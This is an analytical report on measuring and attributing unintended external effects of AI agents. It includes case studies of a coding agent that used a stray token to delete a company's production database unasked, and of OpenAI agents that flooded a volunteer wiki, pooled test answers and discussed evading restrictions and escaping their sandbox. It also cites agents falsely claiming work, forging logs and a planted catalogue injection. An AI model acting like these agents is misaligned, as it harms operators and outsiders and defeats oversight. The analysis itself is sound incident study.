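# Accounting for the Unintended External Effects of AI Agents in Software and Finance

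## What counts as an external effect, and what a record of one contains

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending a message or placing an order, towards a goal someone has set for it. Companies now run agents that edit databases, answer customers, buy supplies and trade. Some of these actions affect people who neither run nor use the agent, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Accounting for such effects means listing them, estimating their size and establishing which agent caused them. The work draws on software engineering, where logs of what programs do are routine, and on economics, which has long had terms for costs to outsiders.

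### Agents, tools and operators

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software turns some of that text into commands to other programs. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this software the harness. The harness offers the model a list of tools, such as searching a calendar, sending an email or querying a database. It passes the model's chosen command to the relevant system and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. It defines the "action space" as everything an agent can reach through its tools and permissions.

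An agent's credentials limit what it can do. When a user connects an agent to a mailbox, the mail service typically issues an authorisation token, which the harness presents with each request in place of a password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two of the standards involved. Agents find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, and OAuth governs the tokens. A token that permits sending mail usually permits sending it to anyone, so an agent can often do more than its task requires.

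Some tool calls only read data, as a calendar search does, while others change something, as a payment changes somebody's balance. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), invoking other systems and changing their state is part of what defines agentic systems, separates them from chat assistants, and lets their errors spread into records and later decisions. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and classed 22% of tool calls as external effects, meaning that they paid, refunded, deleted, updated, sent or created something. "External" there means outside the agent, and many of those calls touch only the user's own account, so the figure measures opportunities to affect outsiders in test tasks rather than actual effects on them.

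The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the operator from the vendor, the company that hosts the language model and logs the calls to it. If a travel firm runs a booking agent on a model hosted by OpenAI, the travel firm is the operator, OpenAI is the vendor, and the customer who asks for a flight is the user. A programmer who runs a coding agent for personal work is both operator and user.

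### External effects, unintended effects and externalities

An external effect is a change, caused by an agent, that falls on someone other than its operator or user. An unintended effect is a change that the task did not call for and that the operator did not want or foresee. An effect can be either one without the other. An agent that sends a tenant a rent reminder on the landlord's instructions has an intended external effect. If an agent deletes the only copy of its user's tax return while tidying folders, the effect is unintended but not external. *Owner-Harm* (2026) uses the term "owner-harm" for cases like this, in which an agent's actions leave its owner worse off by the owner's own measure. An owner who suffers a loss at least has a reason to investigate it. Effects that are both external and unintended are harder to account for, because the people they affect are not the people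 who could explain them.

Such effects arise partly because nobody can write a complete instruction. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that anticipating every situation would cost too much, and that the gaps leave room for negative side effects. Outsiders are especially easy to leave out. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer science's standard model of an agent has two parties, the agent and its programmer or user. The law of agency also deals with third parties, because it grew up around people who do business with them on someone else's behalf.

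Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a decision an externality. The usual example is factory smoke, which harms the neighbours but which the owner has little reason to reduce because he does not pay for the damage. Arthur Pigou, who brought the idea to wide attention in the 1920s, proposed a tax equal to the damage. Such a tax requires a figure for the damage and a party to bill, as does charging operators for what their agents do to others. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the concept to agents under the name "externality of action". They treat it as a cost but acknowledge that a complete account would also subtract benefits, such as those to strangers when an agent corrects an error in a public database.

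### Estimating expected harm

Darapaneni and colleagues also propose a way to think about the size of the problem before anything goes wrong:

Expected harm = P(failure) × Exposure × Action authority × Propagation

Exposure is how much there is to lose in the system the failure hits. Action authority is how much the agent can change without a person's approval. Propagation is the number of further steps, such as tool calls or hand-offs to other agents, that follow before someone catches the failure.

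In the paper's example, a purchasing agent at a manufacturer can reorder consumables for up to 50,000 rupees an order. A vendor's catalogue page contains planted text telling the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders with the remaining vendor at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misreads one page makes one bad order, but the agent keeps ordering until someone corrects the page or stops it. With the other three factors equal, the agent's expected harm is forty times the clerk's. A review after every five orders would cut that harm to an eighth, even if the agent remained as easy to deceive.

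Forty orders at the ceiling come to 2 million rupees, of which a sixth, about 333,000 rupees, is overpayment. The manufacturer, which is the operator, pays that. The external loss is the rival vendor's lost sales, which the manufacturer's books don't record. Darapaneni and colleagues count the manufacturer's cash among the losses of parties outside the delegation, which seems to be a slip, since the manufacturer did the delegating.

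The formula is presented as conceptual and uncalibrated. One of its factors, the agent's authority, is a set of permissions with no natural unit, so someone must invent a scale before multiplying by it. The product is therefore better suited to comparing two designs of the same agent, such as one that issues refunds and one that only drafts them, than to producing a figure in rupees.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a similar formula, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or dollars within reach. Severity is reduced by the chance that someone detects the harm in time and then repairs it. If timely detection has a 50% chance and repair after detection an 80% chance, severity falls by 40%. Because repair depends on detection, even an easily reversible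 effect counts in full if nobody notices it.

### Four channels, and how each hides an effect

A channel is the route by which an action affects others. The four main channels for agents are direct changes to data, messages, load on a shared service, and prices.

Direct changes to data matter to outsiders when they occur in a shared system, meaning a database, website, server or market that several parties use at once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces a run in which an agent renamed an account in such a system instead of searching the directory. Evidence of the error appeared twice in what the agent read back, but the error was not detected or acted on, and its only visible sign was 81 turns of waiting. Restoring the agent's own state would not have restored the account's name. A successful write produces no error message, so an operator cannot find this kind of change by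 looking for error messages.

A write can also take effect after the agent's run has ended. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed agent commands against a local service that applied changes after a short delay. In all 150 delayed trials, a check made when the run ended missed a change that went through afterwards. Because they added the delays deliberately, the result shows that such a check can miss late changes but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

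When an agent sends messages, the operator's metric may improve even as the messages harm recipients. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent instructed to reduce cancellations. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people. The harassment is plain to each recipient, while the operator sees fewer cancellations. Short reports make the problem worse because, as Shi and DiFranzo warn, a concise summary of a long run can hide when the decisive action occurred. No log records the time a stranger spends reading an unwanted message.

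Load is the demand that requests place on a service's limited capacity. In another of Chocron and colleagues' examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overloads a third party's API, the interface through which programs request data. The provider can see the traffic but has nothing linking it to the account behind it. Each request may look ordinary to the operator, and some of the delay affects the provider's other customers, with whom the operator has no contact.

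An agent's effects travel furthest from their source through prices. An agent that buys in quantity uses up the cheapest offers, so the next buyer pays more. The operator's records contain its own orders and the prices it paid, but they cannot contain the price others would have faced without those orders, because that price never existed. The loss may also be spread over so many strangers that none has a reason to complain. Economists distinguish price changes that only move money between traders from direct harms such as smoke damage.

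### The fields of an inventory entry

An inventory lists an agent's known external effects, with one entry for each. The closest existing equivalents are public catalogues of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, Rohith HN and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the largest catalogue specific to agents. It has 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source, a supporting quotation and explicit marks for whatever the source leaves unknown. Of these, 92 concern failures without an attacker, and in 87 of those a real party suffered a consequence. The counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because they depend on what people chose to disclose and nobody knows the total number of agent runs. One record can also cover a whole campaign with many victims, and the data on financial losses was too patchy to analyse.

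An operator's own inventory can be finer. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting for five people. The agent picks an address group with forty members and invites them all. The other thirty-five work for outside organisations and have no part in the meeting, and each spends two minutes reading the invitation, checking a calendar and declining. The entry might look like this:

| Field | What goes in it | The meeting |
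|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent did, and with which tool | Sent one invitation to 40 addresses by email |
| Channel | Data, message, load or price | Message |
| Party affected | Anyone other than the operator and user | 35 people with no part in the meeting |
| Change against the baseline | The difference from a stated comparison | 35 extra invitations, compared with writing to the five only |
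| Size | A quantity with a unit | 35 × 2 minutes = 70 minutes |
| Reversibility | What a repair can restore, and what it cannot | Cancelling frees the calendar slots; the time is gone |
| Time to discovery | From the action to the first person who noticed | 20 minutes, when a recipient wrote back |
| Evidence tying it to the agent | Records that connect the change to this agent | The tool call in the agent's log; the matching message in the sent folder |
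| Who bore the cost | The party that lost time, money or data | The 35 recipients and their employers |

The baseline is the state of affairs with which one compares the outcome, and an entry should state it, since testers choose between several.

Measuring an effect's size takes care when other things depend on what the agent touched. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for rating risky actions, gives one score for the number of people, files or services an action touches directly and another for the knock-on damage to whatever relies on them. It also includes how far the affected party can return to its earlier condition, which is a stricter test than whether the agent has an undo command. In the meeting example, a cancellation notice is itself a message. If each of the thirty-five people spends thirty seconds on it, the repair takes another seventeen and a half minutes of their combined time.

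Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" for effects that are still pending when an agent stops. It lists the action, the system responsible, a handle such as a job number for looking up the effect later, the status at the end of the run and the states that could still follow. They add that an empty record does not establish that there was no effect. The same caution applies to any inventory of effects. Most people would not report losing two minutes, so a loss of two minutes to each of thirty-five people may never be entered, while a loss of seventy minutes to one person very likely would be.

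### Monitoring and attribution

Monitoring means watching and recording what an agent does or what happens in the systems it touches. Attribution means connecting a particular change to whoever or whatever produced it. An operator can monitor an agent closely and still have little that helps the people affected. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, a means of recovery in two, and a way to challenge an action in one. Companies may have controls they do not publish, but a complete log on the operator's server is of no use to someone who was never told about the action and has no reference number to quote.

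Attribution to an owner means establishing whose agent carried out an action. Chocron and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the evidence is split between the affected party, who sees the messages or traffic, and the vendor, who sees the model calls and the accounts that paid for them. Neither can match the two alone. The meeting invitation doesn't have this problem because it arrives under the user's name. Booth and colleagues propose linking agents' actions to identities within an enterprise, but their initial project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

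Establishing which action, by which agent, caused an outcome is a different task. The basic tool is the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The agent's invitation is a cause because, without it, the thirty-five people would not have lost two minutes each. If a colleague had mistakenly added their addresses to the group a year earlier, that mistake would also be a cause, since the time would not have been lost without it either. The test does not divide the seventy minutes between the two causes.

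Applying the test requires knowing what would have happened if events had gone differently. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) uses simulation to find this out. In each episode, an agent handles one payment order while messages between the payment systems go missing, arrive late or arrive twice. An episode has 7.6 such faults on average. Identical inputs always produce an identical episode, so the experimenters can replay it with a single message restored and measure the change in the merchant's loss. Investigators cannot rerun a live mailbox or market this way, so they have to estimate what would have happened.

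## A coding agent deletes a company's production database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted its production database, the live database those firms depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. The founder of PocketOS and Railway both published accounts within days, so the two can be checked against each other.

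### From a credential error to an empty volume

The founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning the key it presented was not the one the system expected. It tried to clear the error by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

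To do that it needed an API token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool, but it also permitted every other operation, including deletion. The agent sent Railway one web request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's API carried out the command without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

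Wiping the volume also deleted all its backups, as Railway had warned in its documentation. The newest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS ran on the old copy until Sunday, when Railway restored a more recent one.

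### Where the accounts differ

Railway published its statement the following Tuesday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found a long-lived token on the user's machine, that the request was properly authenticated, and that the API deleted the volume at once. The two companies had opposite interests in the matter, so these points can count as settled. Only Crane reported the nine-second figure, but it matters little here.

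The agent's exact task is unclear. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* describes it as resolving a minor issue in staging, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task. Neither of these nor Crane's post gives the instruction the agent received. A later post by Crane, quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, says the agent was in Cursor's plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. If the later post is right, Cursor failed to enforce a limit it advertised. It is also unclear whether staging and production shared the volume. Abdelwahab calls it a production volume, while the text the agent wrote afterwards describes it as a staging volume that might have been shared.

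The OECD summary gives a "30-hour outage", but in Crane's post thirty hours is how long he had waited for an answer from Railway. By then his customers were working again on the old backup, with large gaps. The missing three months of records did not return until Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports both chief executives as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they had spoken, which excludes the wait.

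Reports differ on how much data was recovered, mostly because they were written at different times. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* called the loss irretrievable, and The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* described a partial backup with persistent gaps. The OECD entry, dated 27 April, still records significant data loss and doesn't mention the recovery. Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data back, and Crane has confirmed that Railway recovered it. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says that Railway found a more recent backup. Most of the data did return, but the claim that all of it did comes from Railway. A backup cannot contain anything entered after it was made, and none of these accounts gives the time of this one, so a few hours of bookings may still be missing.

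The recovery was possible because Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. PocketOS could not see any of this on the Saturday, so an inventory entry written that day would have listed the last three months of data as unrecoverable. An entry for the same deletion written on Monday would have listed the data as restored.

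An earlier case casts further doubt on the word "permanent". On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) wrote in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same command, and asked whether Railway had any backup. The post does not mention an AI agent. An employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Perhaps Railway could not have helped that customer, or perhaps "permanent" described the support procedure and nobody checked the offsite backups.

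### The losses, ring by ring

The table sets out the affected parties in rings, starting with the company that ran the agent.

| Ring | What changed | Known size | What PocketOS's own logs could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Live database and visible backups gone; a weekend of rebuilding | Three months of data, for about two days | Nearly all of it: the agent's command and the failure of the software |
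| Car-rental firms | No record of recent bookings or customers; emergency manual work | Number of firms not published | Part of it: long-standing clients appear in the old backup, the newest do not |
| People renting cars | Arrived to collect cars from firms that could not find their bookings | Unknown | Only who was due that weekend, and only after the recovery |
| Railway and its other customers | Emergency recovery, public criticism, a changed API, worry about backups | Unknown | Nothing beyond PocketOS's own messages with Railway |

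PocketOS was the operator, so its own loss was unintended but not external. The external effects begin with the rental firms. Crane spent Saturday helping them reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, a payment processor. Some firms had joined within the previous ninety days. Stripe was still billing them, but they had no account in the restored database, and Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. The deletion had also removed some of the records PocketOS needed to identify who had been harmed, so it had to use data from other companies' systems.

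Much less is known about the renters. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* mentions firms that could not find records for people arriving to pick up cars, but it takes this from Crane. Once the data had been restored, PocketOS could have counted the bookings due for collection that Saturday. That count would give an upper limit on the number of renters affected, but it would not show who waited, who paid more elsewhere or who noticed nothing. Public catalogues are no more informative about renters. AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page lists PocketOS, its customers and car-rental businesses as affected, but not renters. The OECD entry includes consumers, but it classifies the incident partly under real estate, presumably because of the word "rental".

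Railway could trace the request to an account through the token, but could not tell from the request that an AI agent had sent it because, as Abdelwahab notes, the API treated it like any command from an automated deployment script. The evidence that an agent was involved was in PocketOS's record of the Cursor session.

Within a week, Railway changed how its API handles deletion. Its changelog of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), announced that volumes deleted through the API would be recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already were. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. Another customer, sungkhum, had raised the PocketOS case on the support forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, where a user reported adding a separate backup to a project because of the case.

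An undo window helps only if the restore works, and it can cause problems of its own. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer describes reattaching a deleted volume in July, within the window, and still being unable to open its files. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a user who could not redeploy a service because a deleted volume still in its 48-hour grace period counted against the account's limit.

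### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with several paragraphs accusing itself. They open with an obscene instruction never to guess. The agent then wrote that it had guessed, had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware took it to mean the model had known at the time that it was breaking its rules.

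The text is weak evidence for that. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, which by the time Crane asked would have included the rules, the command and his question. A different model that took no part in the deletion could have written much the same list from the same material. The harness stores commands, their results and sometimes text that the model produced before acting, but not what inside the model led to the command. Commenters on Hacker News objected on these grounds that the "confession" was only plausible text. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributed the confession's tone to the obsequiousness of the models behind consumer chatbots. A model with that habit will tend to apologise to an angry owner whatever caused the deletion. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*,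 reports another apology, from a Claude Code agent that had deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds.

The confession is also an unreliable account of the rules. The one rule it quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent had instead sent a web request to a cloud provider, which that wording does not cover. The confession's argument for applying the rule anyway is that deleting a volume is far worse than the forbidden commands. That is reasonable, but someone relying on the confession would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear prohibition, when the quoted rule had a gap.

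Agents' reports about their own work are often wrong in simpler ways. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 547 reported failures of coding assistants. In 86 of them the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it forged evidence, such as a fake log. In one report, a developer had told the agent to add code without modifying any existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file anyway. Although the change was still there, the agent then said that it had reverted it and that a comparison of the files was clean.

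Text written after the deletion can still suggest what to check. For example, Railway's records could confirm whether the two environments shared a volume. Anything the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, because the outcome could not have influenced it. The strongest test would be to rebuild the session in a sealed copy of the system and run it several hundred times from the credential error onwards, changing one thing at a time, such as removing the token or rewording the rule. A sharp drop in deletions after one change would identify a cause.

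### Model, tool, provider or company

The argument for blaming the model is that a competent person who hit a credential error would have asked someone before deleting a disk. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. Several Hacker News commenters gave the common reply that no prompt can rule out a destructive command, so whoever runs an agent must plan for one. This seems right as engineering advice. It would not excuse a model that often took destructive actions without asking, but one incident is not enough to tell how often a model does this.

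Cursor is the harness in this case, and can block a command before it runs. Crane points out that Cursor advertises guardrails in its documentation against commands that could destroy production environments. He also cites a bug in plan mode that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. In Cursor's defence, a filter would have had to recognise that an ordinary-looking web request to one provider would destroy a database. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article includes no reply from either.

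The documents best support the case against Railway's interface, because Railway's dashboard already offered the protection that its API lacked. Crane wanted the API to demand a typed confirmation, but commenters objected that an agent would simply supply it. A 48-hour delay avoids that problem because it applies whatever the caller sends. The two sides' claims about tokens partly address different questions. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, but concedes that the token-creation flow made the broadest token the easiest to get. These limits restrict where a token works but may not restrict what it can do there, so a token meant for managing a live project's domains might still be able to delete that project's database.

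PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. PC Gamer quotes a reply in which Crane compared the vendors' safeguards to car airbags that a buyer pays for but that turn out not to exist, and then admitted, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* traces the loss in part to a decision to give the agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because the company thought the token only managed domains. The security specialists in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* also treat the case as an access control problem. Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point argues there that each agent needs its own account, with the fewest permissions its job allows and a live audit trail.

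If any one of these four contributions had been absent, the data would probably have survived. The but-for test therefore counts all four as causes and does not rank them, a problem that formal accounts of joint causation address. Deciding how to prevent such a deletion is easier, because narrow permissions, delayed deletion and separate backups work whatever led the agent to send the command, and installing them does not require understanding the model. The owner of DataTalks.Club, a course platform whose production database a Claude Code agent had deleted, seems to have reasoned this way. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. The owner then added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, but did not change the agent.

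### What 547 reported failures add

PocketOS became famous because millions of people saw its founder's post. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for less publicized cases in GitHub issues, which are public reports of problems with software. They gathered 16,586 issues about 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code, and used the votes of three language models to narrow them to 789 apparent safety failures. Three people then read those and confirmed 547, leaving out setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational consequences. All 547 arose in ordinary use, without an attacker.

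The researchers graded severity from 1 to 5. They put 150 incidents (27%) at level 5, which means immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 (32%) at level 4, which means severe harm that people could repair with a lot of work. The other 221 were at level 3 or below. The PocketOS deletion looked like level 5 on Saturday but level 4 by Monday. GitHub users often write soon after the damage occurs, so some of the 150 incidents may also have turned out to be repairable.

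An incident could involve several kinds of damage, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Damage | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or broken systems | 411 | 75.1% |
| Data loss | 170 | 31.1% |
| Security breach | 101 | 18.5% |
| Financial loss | 48 | 8.8% |
| Loss of a working feature | 18 | 3.3% |
| Legal or compliance risk | 11 | 2.0% |

Several elements of the PocketOS case recur in the collection. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 221 incidents, carried out destructive operations in 134 and bypassed access controls in 100. In one report, a developer asked for help with an authorisation error, and the agent searched the machine for credentials, found secrets in a settings file and put them into a web request, much as the PocketOS agent did with its token. Other failures took far longer to notice. One agent set up an enterprise-grade database for 35 megabytes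 of data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a service that should have cost about $30.

The study's findings on causes are less certain than its counts of damage, partly because GitHub reports rarely include a full record of what the agent did. The researchers tried to separate failures of the model from failures of the surrounding software in a sample of 15. They attributed nine to the model and six to the software, but call this result preliminary. They also illustrate some causes with agents' own admissions, such as one agent's statement that it had been taking shortcuts, but these admissions have the same weakness as the PocketOS confession.

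As with the Agent Incident Registry, these counts cannot be turned into failure rates, because the number of runs is unknown. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the incidents, or about 356, against 46 for documentation. If developers had run agents ten million times on bug fixing and setup and half a million times on documentation, the rates would be about 36 reported failures per million runs for the first group and 92 for documentation, making documentation riskier. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this limitation and describe their figures as concentrations among reported incidents. Elsewhere, however, they write that permission to change things "significantly increases the likelihood" of a breakdown, which such data cannot establish.

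The sample leans towards popular tools with busy issue pages and towards failures that someone noticed, and it probably misses many that companies dealt with privately. Monthly counts roughly doubled between June and July 2025, which could reflect worse agents, more users or more willingness to complain. The data stop in January 2026, so they do not cover the models now in use. They are also limited as a measure of external effects, because the damage categories do not separate the developer's own losses from other people's, and the reports come from people who use the tools. A traveller whose booking had vanished from a rental firm's screen would complain to the rental firm, not on the tool's issue page.

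## Agents leave 18,000 posts on volunteer-run wikis

DseWiki is a German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. It is about 25 years old and was nearly dormant by 2026, with about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, AI agents edited it about 17,000 times. OpenAI was running the agents on a web-research task and had intended them only to read the web. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts and thought they looked like spam. Whereas PocketOS knew within minutes that its database was gone, nobody publicly connected the DseWiki posts with OpenAI until September.

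### The task and the posts

Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues reconstructed the task from what the agents wrote (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, 2026). Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up online. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes in which it did not know what would come next. It then had about 65 seconds for each later question. An agent that knew those questions in advance could spend the break finding the answers. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a note from one could save another most of the work.

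The earliest posts on DseWiki were lists of useful links. From 16 June the agents wrote to each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. Some also tried to predict the test's next questions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In other posts, agents shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that some discussed attacking the wiki's software and impersonating its moderators.

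Most of the dates below come from Von Arx and colleagues. The date the moderator noticed the posts comes from Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents try to edit another public wiki |
| 24 May | First successful post on DseWiki |
| 2 June | The moderator notices the posts and begins deleting them |
| 16 June | Start of a week with about 13,000 edits |
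| 19 June | An agent notes that pages are disappearing in alphabetical order and makes a backup page whose name begins with ZZZ |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI-related internet addresses first view the wiki |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 26 June | Visits come from 33 OpenAI-related addresses in one day |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits, on a different topic |
| Late July | The moderator finishes clearing up |
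| 4 September | Von Arx and colleagues publish their report |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the episode |

Published totals vary. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts across all the sites they found, including about 17,000 on DseWiki. Several news reports give "more than 15,000" edits, and others place all 18,000 posts on DseWiki. The agents signed with more than 3,700 different names, or roughly five posts per name. The number of agents may differ from the number of names, because one agent could use several names and two agents could pick the same one.

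Automatic catalogues were less accurate. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for the episode. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. A yearly count of incidents based on that database would include the episode twice, each time in the wrong year.

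### What the clean-up cost

The moderator deleted pages one at a time. Business Today (2026) reports that this took at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks, and tens of hours in total. If both figures are right, many evenings took much longer than a few minutes, since even twenty hours over 42 evenings averages nearly half an hour per evening.

For five days in June, agents created pages faster than the wiki's moderator could delete them. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports the researchers' estimate that the agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100, so the backlog grew by about 300 pages a day, or 1,500 over the five days. Edits outnumbered new pages because the agents kept returning to existing ones. They also replaced the wiki's front page with their own collection of links, and the moderator restored it nine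 times. After the edits stopped on 22 June, clearing the remaining pages took another five weeks.

This is one of the easier external effects to measure. DseWiki had averaged two edits a year, so almost every edit in those weeks counts as a change from the baseline. Measuring the effect on a busy wiki would have required separating the agents' edits from thousands of ordinary ones. Most of the changes to pages could be undone, but the moderator could not recover the evenings lost to them. The site had few readers, so the effects on them were probably small.

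Whether the agents also attacked the wiki is disputed. According to Gulf News, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik described some of the activity as attempted hacking, but OpenAI rejected that description based on the material it had seen. The moderator spent the same hours either way, but calling the activity attempted hacking affects which reporting rules apply.

### How outsiders found and rebuilt the posts

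After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, Von Arx and colleagues searched the public internet for traces of other agents. They were not looking for DseWiki specifically. According to their account, which Willison quotes, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to. Its answer included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it listed UseModWiki, an old wiki program. DseWiki appears to run on a version of that program.

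By then the moderator had deleted the agents' pages, but wikis normally keep earlier versions of their pages, and the researchers used this edit history to reconstruct the deleted ones. A few deleted pages are permanently lost because DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and another site the agents used saves only those longer than 100.

The researchers published the rebuilt pages with personal information removed, along with the underlying data, and Willison turned the data into a searchable database the same day. This let others check the main claims without asking the researchers or OpenAI. The published data contain only posts the researchers believed to be from agents, plus the moderators' deletions, so a reader looking for posts they had wrongly left out would have to go back to the wiki itself.

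### Whose agents they were

Identifying OpenAI as the agents' owner meant claiming both that it was the vendor of their model and that it was their operator. Most of the early evidence concerns the vendor claim.

The agents' names are the most obvious clue to their origin, but also the easiest to fake. About half of them appeared to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. Even if the names were not a hoax, another company's model might have used them by mistake, since models trained on ChatGPT's output sometimes describe themselves as ChatGPT. A hoax is less likely because many names contained dates that did not match the day of posting, which would be an odd detail for a hoaxer to invent. The researchers think each agent had been told it was running on a different,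 randomly chosen date, as is common in artificial tests.

Internet addresses are harder to choose freely. SiliconANGLE reports that 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses to train and run its models. That mostly rules out a scattered group of people posting from home. But Azure rents computers to anyone who pays, so another customer's agents would have produced the same figure.

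Within minutes of an edit from Azure, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT's web-page fetching tool. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from such addresses in June. These requests would be difficult to explain if the agents had run on another company's model. But a customer using OpenAI's models could have generated them, so they are better evidence of whose model the agents used than of who operated the agents.

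The visits of 21 June are a different kind of evidence, which outsiders could see only because the wiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, as few sites do. Thirteen of the addresses belong to blocks that public registries list under OpenAI's name, and the pattern of page views looked like a person browsing. The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI staff because their behaviour was similar, which is a weaker basis. In their first version, the researchers called the visitors "OpenAI-related IP addresses", and in a later one they called them OpenAI employees. The earlier wording is closer to what a log can establish, since an address identifies a network, not the person using it. Even if all the visitors were employees, their visits would show only that people at OpenAI had heard of the wiki, possibly because they were looking at a customer's agents.

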